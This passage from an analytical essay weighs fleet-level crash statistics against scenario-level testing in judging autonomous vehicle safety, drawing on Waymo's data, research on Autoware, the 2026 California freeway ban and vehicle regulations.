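| Respond to a vehicle turning left | 99 | 55.6% | Fail |
| Respond to a pedestrian at a crosswalk | 50 | 0% | Pass |
| Respond to a pedestrian crossing elsewhere | 33 | 78.8% | Fail |

The estimated crash rate was 3.01 per 1,000 miles, or one crash every 332 miles, about 1,000 times the human rate of one every 333,000 miles. An engineer could not see from the crash rate alone that the software copes with pedestrians at crosswalks but hits most of those who cross elsewhere. The competency results show this, but a regulator could not use them alone to work out how often the car crashes. They also count the left turn, which had seven collisions in 273 runs, as the same kind of failure as the last row.

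The simulated traffic also exposed specific faults. In one small roundabout, the software sometimes planned a new path around an entering vehicle and then got stuck. The researchers reported this to Autoware's developers, who fixed it. An outside test can therefore lead to the cause of a fault, at least if the testers keep the individual runs and the developers cooperate.

Autoware received the exact positions of all other road users, so these tests did not cover its perception. The pedestrian collisions must have come from later steps, such as predicting people's movements or planning the car's path. The method adjusts the simulated human drivers' errors to match crash statistics, so the fact that they crashed almost exactly as often as real drivers is weaker evidence for the simulator's accuracy than it looks. These problems are unlikely to explain a thousandfold difference in crash rate,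 but they would matter for a car that crashed about as often as human drivers do.

### Drawing the groups

Whoever defines the groups can hide a failure by combining it with easier scenarios. If Liu and colleagues had combined the two kinds of pedestrian crossing, the group would have had 78 collisions in 249 runs, or 31%. Combining all 14 skills gives about 22%. Both larger groups would still fail under their strict rule. But under a rule that allows some collisions, a developer could add easy crosswalk cases until the group's collision rate was within the limit, without improving how the car responds to pedestrians who cross elsewhere.

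Comparing the car with a reference driver makes easy cases less useful for this purpose, because both pass them. But good results can still cancel out bad ones. Suppose a group contains 300 scenarios with adults and 100 with children, and the car has 12 fewer collisions than the reference driver with adults but eight more with children. The car passes because it has four fewer collisions overall. Separate groups for adults and children would reveal the worse result with children, and fixing the groups before the tests would prevent a developer from rearranging them to suit the results.

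Smaller groups have a different problem because their scores are noisy. Liu and colleagues also tested a Tesla running Full Self-Driving software on a track, in five cases with a turning vehicle and five with a child-sized dummy crossing the road. The car passed all ten. Even if the cases had been independent random samples, a car that failed 45% of the time would have a 5% chance of passing all five cases in a group.

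The effect of the invented update would be hard to detect even with a separate group for hidden pedestrians. To have an 80% chance of noticing an increase from 1% to 1.3%, the developer would need about 20,000 representative tests of each version. Harder scenarios that raised the two rates to 10% and 13% would reduce this to about 1,800 tests of each version, which is still almost five times the size of Waymo's average group. Running both versions in the same scenarios should reduce the number further.

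Having more groups also makes it harder for a good car to pass them all. If it has a 95% chance of passing each of 35 groups, and the results are independent, its chance of passing all of them is only 17%. The developer can respond by running more tests. Using larger groups or lower minimum scores would take less work, but both make it easier to miss a real weakness.

### Judgements that outsiders cannot check

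Waymo says that when it published the twelve criteria, no other company had shared as much detail about its safety processes. Liu and colleagues nevertheless describe companies' testing protocols as largely inaccessible. These statements can both be true because Favarò and colleagues publish the wording of the criteria but not the targets, and one threshold in the high-severity assessment appears only as "X%". They say that the industry and regulators need to discuss which measurements can represent residual risk and then agree on minimum values.

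In 2022, the car had to do at least as well as the reference driver in every group. Under the 2025 wording, minimum scores vary between groups, but these numbers are also missing, so a reader cannot tell whether the car may now pass a group with a worse result than the reference driver's.

Waymo has internal checks on these decisions. The team that writes the safety case is separate from the people who run the tests, and another internal reviewer looks for bias. This should catch some mistakes, but they all work for the company whose product they are assessing.

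Even a single published comparison can be difficult to check. The Robot Report noted that the 14 mph figure for the Santa Monica collision was hard to verify because Waymo had not released a video. If the figure came from NIEON, an outsider would also need to know when Waymo considered the child's movement to have become surprising. That timing matters because if the simulated driver began braking a tenth of a second earlier, the impact speed would be roughly 2 mph lower.

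## Whether either level of evidence is enough alone

Outsiders can count Waymo's crashes, although they cannot check the targets it sets for itself. Companies that run automated vehicles in the United States must report crashes to NHTSA, and Waymo compares its crashes with police records of human driving in the same areas. Through June 2026, its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver and had 82% fewer crashes with a reported injury than average human drivers would have had over that distance. In November 2026, California's Department of Motor Vehicles nevertheless barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways, calling their operation there an imminent hazard to public safety.

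Neither a good crash record nor the car's behaviour in particular situations seems to be enough alone. Relying only on the crash record would require explaining what the DMV got wrong, and looking only at behaviour in particular situations would give too little weight to 841 fewer injury crashes.

### The case for the fleet record

The argument that a crash record is enough has three premises:

1. A vehicle is safe if its risk is no higher than society accepts.
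2. Risk is expected harm.
3. Crash rates measure that harm.

Society already tolerates the risk of human driving, so a fleet that crashes far less often must be safe.

This is a strong argument, partly because a fleet record includes situations nobody thought to list and does not depend on a simulator. Waymo also publishes the underlying data, so others can repeat the calculation.

An outside study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which American insurers fund, reached a similar result. It compared about 50 million driverless Waymo miles from 2021 to 2024 with human driving in the same places. The robotaxis had 1.28 crashes per million miles and the human drivers 4.06, so the robotaxis had 68% fewer, according to TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026). Austin was the exception, with a higher crash rate for Waymo than for human drivers, according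 to Benzinga's *Waymo Robotaxis Crashed 68% Less Than Human Drivers in Three Major Cities* (2026).

Waymo reports 84% fewer injury crashes in Austin up to June 2026. The two results concern different kinds of crash, and Austin probably supplied few of the miles before 2025, so the exception may be due to chance. Still, a reader who saw only the combined 68% would not know about the exception.

### Who bears the remaining risk

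People may accept a danger that everyone shares and reject a smaller one that falls mainly on a particular group. In *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles*, the safety engineer Philip Koopman and the law professor William Widen argue that acceptable safety requires more than a lower net risk than human driving, partly because risk can be transferred from one group to another.

Waymo's figures answer the simplest version of this worry. The table compares the injury crashes that human drivers would have had over 271.3 million miles with those Waymo's cars had, whoever was at fault:

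| Type of injury crash | Expected with human drivers | Waymo | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Between vehicles at an intersection | 404 | 15 | −96% |
| With a pedestrian | 93 | 7 | −93% |
| With a cyclist | 65 | 9 | −86% |
| With a motorcyclist | 43 | 8 | −82% |
| One vehicle runs into the back of another | 169 | 88 | −48% |

The benefit is uneven, but people in cars are not made safer by putting pedestrians and cyclists at greater risk. The table has no separate rows for children, road workers or firefighters, so it doesn't show whether risk has shifted to them.

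Koopman and Widen are also concerned about the Tenderloin, a small and disadvantaged district of San Francisco. Of 74 robotaxi incidents the city's fire department reported, 11 happened in or near the district. However, they also describe it as one of the busiest places in the country for emergency responders. If 15% of the city's emergency calls came from there, about 11 incidents would be expected. Residents could still object that companies chose to test in their neighbourhood, but the count does not show that the cars drive worse there.

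The effect on safety also depends on how the passengers would otherwise have travelled. Koopman and Widen point out that public transport is much safer than human-driven cars, so robotaxis that attract people away from it could increase injuries. Suppose a million trips cause ten injuries by human-driven car, two by robotaxi and one by bus. Robotaxis then reduce injuries only if more than one in nine of their passengers would otherwise have gone by car and the rest by bus. That condition is probably easy to meet in most American cities, but comparing crashes per mile cannot show whether it is met.

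### Harm without a crash

Several of Koopman and Widen's cases involve no crash. A robotaxi dragged downed power lines and barrier tape along a street. Another drove through a construction zone and got stuck in wet concrete. One manufacturer had to recall driving software that it had programmed to roll illegally through stop signs at up to 5.6 mph.

Waymo's comparison does not count incidents like these. It even leaves out crashes in which the robotaxi touched nothing, such as when two other vehicles collide while swerving around it. This is fair to Waymo, because police records do not count human-driven vehicles that avoided contact either. But if robotaxis stop in awkward places more often than human drivers, the comparison will leave out some of the difference.

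A defender of the fleet record could argue that unlawful or careless driving matters only because it tends to hurt people. On this view, rolling through a stop sign at an empty junction does no harm, and human drivers do it every day. Koopman and Widen acknowledge that people make all of the mistakes on their list. The argument is weaker for robotaxis that obstruct firefighters. None of the San Francisco incidents definitively harmed anyone, but someone could die because a robotaxi delayed a fire engine, and the robotaxi might not appear in any crash report.

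Another response is to widen the definition of harm. In *A Review of Conceptualizations of Safety and Risk*, Nolte, Brettin and colleagues (2025) treat harm as a violation of the values people hold, which can include legality and mobility as well as physical wellbeing. They think Koopman and Widen overlook that existing definitions of risk already allow for this broader view of harm.

If harm can include breaking the law, it is easier to accept that risk is expected harm, but crash rates then measure only part of the harm. If harm means only injury and damage, crash rates measure it fairly well, but people can reasonably expect more from a safe vehicle than few injuries. The argument for relying on the fleet record alone is therefore incomplete under either definition.

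### The credibility paradox

Crash rates are an imperfect measure even of injuries, because human drivers' minor crashes are poorly recorded and an automated fleet has few serious crashes to compare. Favaro and colleagues describe this problem as the "credibility paradox".

Waymo now assumes that 32% of human injury crashes go unreported, up from the 24.3% that Favaro and colleagues used. To correct for this, it divides the reported human rate by 0.68, which gives 3.77 injury crashes per million miles, compared with 0.67 for Waymo's own vehicles.

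Without any correction for unreported crashes, the human rate would be about 2.56 and Waymo's advantage would shrink from 82% to about 74%. With the older estimate of underreporting, the advantage would be about 80%. The true share of unreported crashes may vary between cities, but no plausible value would reverse it.

The comparison of minor crashes is much less certain. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Data to Human Benchmarks* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, 2023) covers 7.1 million driverless miles and considers two human benchmarks for San Francisco. Police records, corrected for unreported crashes, gave about 10.5 crashes per million miles. Sensors in a fleet used mostly for ride-hailing gave 64.9. A robotaxi fleet with 20 such crashes per million miles would crash almost twice as often as human drivers by the police benchmark, but about a third as often by the sensor benchmark.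 Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues therefore called their comparison of all crashes, including the most minor, inconclusive.

Part of the difficulty is deciding which crashes to count. In 41% of the crashes Waymo reports, excluding those with pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists, every vehicle's velocity changed by less than 1 mph. Few human drivers would report such a minor collision, and many might not notice it.

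#### Serious injuries and deaths

For serious injuries, the paradox has weakened as the fleet has grown. Waymo reports 95% fewer crashes with a serious injury or death, or 55 fewer crashes, which implies about 58 expected crashes and three actual ones. The usual 95% interval for a count of three runs from about 0.6 to 8.8, so the reduction is probably between 85% and 99%. Waymo marks a crash as "unknown" in this category if it could not obtain the police report in time. One or two missing cases would matter with a count of only three, but the total would still be far below 58.

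The evidence on deaths alone is weaker. At the national rate that Kalra and Paddock used, human drivers would have about three deaths over 271.3 million miles. Waymo's headline figure covers three crashes that caused death or serious injury. If all three had been fatal, the fleet would have roughly matched the national death rate. Even with no deaths, 271.3 million miles is just short of the 275 million that Kalra and Paddock calculated were needed for 95% confidence.

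#### Old miles and new software

The miles also come from many versions of the software. MIT researcher Bryan Reimer told Fortune that constant changes make it difficult to draw definitive conclusions from miles that older versions drove, one of several cautions in *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (Sataua, 2026).

In the study of 7.1 million miles, which ended in October 2023, Waymo's cars had 80% fewer injury crashes than human drivers. By June 2026 they had driven almost 40 times as far, in more cities and with newer software, and the reduction was 82%. The methods changed a little, but such a stable result suggests that Waymo's updates have not usually made the cars much worse.

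That is reassuring about a typical update, but any particular update could still introduce a new fault. Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues point out that nobody can use a record of past crashes to approve a system before it is deployed. They conclude that a crash rate below the human rate does not by itself establish the absence of unreasonable risk. Even with a large fleet, this timing problem returns with each new version and each new kind of road.

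### The freeway ban

Waymo began offering passengers freeway trips in California in November 2025. By the following autumn, it allowed freeway driving in five of its 13 operating areas (Aguilar Prieto, 2026, *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*). The human benchmark behind the 82% figure excludes freeways, so the figure doesn't show whether the cars are safer than human drivers on freeways.

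On 18 May 2026, Waymo cars drove into active construction zones. The DMV imposed restrictions, and Waymo paused freeway rides nationwide. KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’* (2026), which covers the later ban, links these incidents to a June recall of nearly 4,000 robotaxis meant to stop them from driving into such zones. Freeway rides returned gradually from late July.

On 5 November, three cars entered an active construction closure on U.S. Route 101 near Burlingame. In a separate incident, a robotaxi tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. The DMV's order took effect on 11 November and covers the permits for carrying passengers and for driverless testing, according to MyNewsLA's *DMV Grounds Waymo Robotaxis on California Freeways, Including LA* (2026). Waymo then stopped driverless freeway rides in all its markets.

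Waymo said that the recent incidents caused no injuries or collisions. They therefore didn't add to its crash rate, though they may still have added to the risk. If there had been ten such incursions, each with a 5% chance of seriously injuring a worker, there would still have been a 60% chance that nobody was seriously hurt. A handful of incidents without injuries is weak evidence about what would happen after many more, so somebody who cares only about expected harm can still agree with the DMV.

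A dangerous fault can easily go unnoticed when the overall reduction in serious injuries is this large. Ten incursions, each with a 5% chance of causing a serious injury, would cause half a serious injury on average. Adding that to Waymo's count would raise it from 3 to 3.5, against 58 for human drivers, and lower the reduction only from about 95% to 94%.

The comparison with human drivers also doesn't match the question the DMV faced, which was whether the freeway service in its current state was better than no freeway service. The agency could restrict freeway driving without ending the rest of the service, and Waymo continued to provide more than half a million rides a week on surface streets. The good record on city streets does little to settle the freeway question. The answer isn't obvious, because some passengers will now travel in human-driven cars instead, which also crash.

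Event-level evidence had pointed to this hazard well before 2026, and an injury rate could not have revealed it. In 2024, Koopman and Widen listed the robotaxi in wet concrete, along with other cars that entered closed roads.

After the school-bus recall of December 2025, the regulator similarly began to examine whether the software update had worked. Both recalls concerned how the cars responded to one kind of situation. Incidents continued after both, although the overall injury rate was very low throughout.

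### Passing every scenario

Perhaps developers should disregard totals and require only that the car behaves acceptably in every scenario they analyse. Operators of automated vehicles arguably owe reasonable care to each person their cars meet, and cannot make up for carelessness towards one person by protecting others. Similarly, a human driver who speeds past a school is careless even after thirty years without an accident.

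Car makers have long worked in a similar way. Koopman and Widen write that engineers following ISO 26262 usually identify hazards, reduce each hazard's risk until it is no longer unreasonable, and then consider the vehicle safe. The standard does not explicitly require them to calculate the combined risk.

Many small risks can add up to a large one. If engineers found 300 hazards and reduced each to one severe injury per billion hours, the hazards together would cause 300 severe injuries per billion hours. That is twice the figure of 150 for human drivers in the BMW examples of Werling and colleagues. An engineer who looked at any one hazard would see nothing wrong. UL 4600, a safety standard written for autonomous vehicles, strongly recommends adding up the risks.

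Components that have each passed a safety assessment can also form an unsafe vehicle. For example, a perception system might report pedestrians half a second late, which its specification allows, while the planning software is designed for no delay. Nolte and Maurer describe safety as an emergent property, meaning one that belongs to the whole system and is more than the sum of its parts' properties.

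The same thing can happen with whole cars. It may be sensible for one robotaxi to stop on a quiet street when it loses its phone connection. Koopman and Widen describe a mass stranding attributed to a concert elsewhere that overloaded the phone network. If 30 cars stop at once, they can block an ambulance's route even though each car has done what its designers intended.

Waymo's approval criteria account for this. Favarò and colleagues include target rates for improper stops and for "strandings", in which somebody has to retrieve the car. The targets depend on the planned size of the deployment, because a stranding rate that is barely noticeable in a city with 50 cars could be a serious nuisance with 5,000.

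Some problems also show up only in counts of many events. In Waymo's data, almost half of the injury crashes (88 of roughly 182) are rear-end crashes. A reviewer might find that the driver behind was at fault in most of them. But Waymo's advantage in the earlier table is smallest for this type of crash, so it would be worth checking whether the cars brake in ways that other drivers don't expect. The total of 88 is still well below the human figure of 169, so it is a reason to investigate but doesn't show that the cars are dangerous.

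Finally, the car also has to behave acceptably in scenarios that the developer did not analyse. Waymo presumably tested its corrective actions before freeway rides returned in July, but three cars entered a closure in November. The tests may have covered too few closures, or the wrong kinds. Requiring acceptable behaviour in every analysed scenario gives a developer no reason to look for missing ones, and might discourage the search, because each new scenario is another chance to fail.

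### Why combining the levels leaves a disagreement

Favarò and colleagues call the debate between aggregate measures and acceptable behaviour in single events a "false choice". They say both are necessary to determine whether the residual risk is acceptable. They also think it misrepresents the parties' beliefs to treat the debate as a dispute between utilitarian ethics, which judges choices by total benefit, and deontological ethics, which judges them by principles.

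Evidence from single incidents and statistical evidence don't belong to opposing moral theories. A utilitarian has good reason to investigate a single incident in a construction zone, because it may be a sign of many future injuries. Someone who believes in a duty of care also needs statistics, because whether an action is careless depends partly on how likely it is to hurt someone.

But Favarò and colleagues also suggest that a more holistic approach "naturally" resolves the tension, which is harder to accept. Suppose an update would prevent ten injuries a year to people in cars but cause two to road workers. Combining both kinds of evidence would make these numbers more certain, but people who agreed on them could still disagree about releasing the update. In a note, Favarò and colleagues say they do not mean to dismiss the moral questions, but a developer who uses both levels still needs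 a way to decide when the two conflict.

Either level could be allowed to block a release, so that a system would need both a good total and safe behaviour in tests. Applied strictly, this rule would stop an entire fleet because of a fault on one type of road. The California restriction suggests a more practical version, in which the fleet stops driving only in the conditions where the unacceptable behaviour occurs. This works for freeways, which a robotaxi can avoid, but it would be much harder to apply to school buses, which can appear on almost any street.

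Public discussion has tended to concentrate on totals, and the companies are partly responsible. Koopman and Widen say that Waymo and Cruise both promoted the positive risk balance as their main criterion when communicating about safety. Favarò and colleagues say that Waymo has long advocated using both levels. A company could without contradiction advocate both levels and mainly advertise the total, since one figure of 82% is much easier to advertise than twelve approval criteria. But people who know only that figure will be surprised when a regulator restricts the cars.

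### What regulators ask for

The main rules on automated driving refer to both totals and particular events:

| Rule | Overall risk | Particular situations |
|---|---|---|
| UN Regulation No. 157 | No higher than with a competent and careful human driver | No collisions that are reasonably foreseeable and preventable; minimum following distances |
| EU Regulation 2022/1426, original text | No higher than with a manually driven vehicle in comparable services and situations | Technical requirements for specified scenarios |
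| UN regulation on driverless systems, adopted in June 2026 | A safety case, with no single prescribed metric in the draft companion text | The same safety case |

Some event-level rules in Regulation No. 157 are precise, such as the following distance, but Op den Camp and de Gelder also point to a "soft" requirement that the car aim for stable motion in its lane to avoid confusing other road users. The regulation provides no strict measure of stability, so the manufacturer describes how the car responds and the authorities can make spot checks.

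Even the rule against foreseeable and preventable collisions requires aggregate evidence. To decide what is foreseeable, a developer needs to know how often a situation occurs in the ODD. A pedestrian stepping out from behind a van qualifies, but a piano falling from a van probably does not. There has to be some frequency between these two below which the rule no longer applies. Op den Camp and de Gelder cite a method that uses statistics to find the foreseeable scenarios and then checks whether a competent human driver could prevent a collision in each.

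The European regulation follows the earlier UN text closely, but Nolte, Brettin and colleagues note that it does not apply this concept throughout. Both documents accept that some risk will remain. Manufacturers must now work from the European text as amended in 2026.

Waymo's cars operate under American rules, but their record shows how difficult the overall comparisons would be. Their injury crash rate is about 18% of the human average, so a competent and careful driver would have to be more than 5.6 times as safe as the average driver to do better than Waymo. It is unclear whether that is realistic. Waymo says it can't calculate a crash rate for drivers who are always attentive, because nobody knows how many miles people drive attentively. The European comparison with "comparable services" has a similar problem, since Waymo says there are no public data on taxis and ride-hailing for the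 full range of crash types.

#### Regulators in the United States

NHTSA mainly acts on particular problems. Koopman and Widen say it looks for compliance with specific vehicle standards and for defects it can link to a pattern of losses. It has not historically considered whether a vehicle lowers total risk. This fits the school-bus recall, which went ahead although the fleet was injuring far fewer people per mile than human drivers did.

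Under rules its DMV approved in April 2026, California also requires manufacturers of light vehicles to test for at least 50,000 miles with a safety driver and another 50,000 without one before applying for deployment (Fredly, 2026, *California Approves Rules Allowing Automakers to Test, Deploy Heavy-Duty Autonomous Vehicles*).

A distance of 50,000 miles is very weak aggregate evidence. At the injury crash rate for human drivers in Waymo's comparison, 3.77 per million miles, a car would have about a 17% chance of an injury crash over that distance. A car ten times as dangerous would still have a 15% chance of having none. The requirement makes more sense as a way to ensure that the manufacturer has some experience and has seen its car in many different situations.

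To return to California's freeways, Waymo has to show that its cars can safely detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other hazards. This requirement concerns behaviour in particular situations, but the DMV will also have to decide how many successful encounters are enough. If the cars handled 20 representative closures correctly, then at 95% confidence they could still be entering as many as about one in seven. Showing with the same confidence that they enter fewer than one in 1,000 would take about 3,000 representative closures without a mistake.
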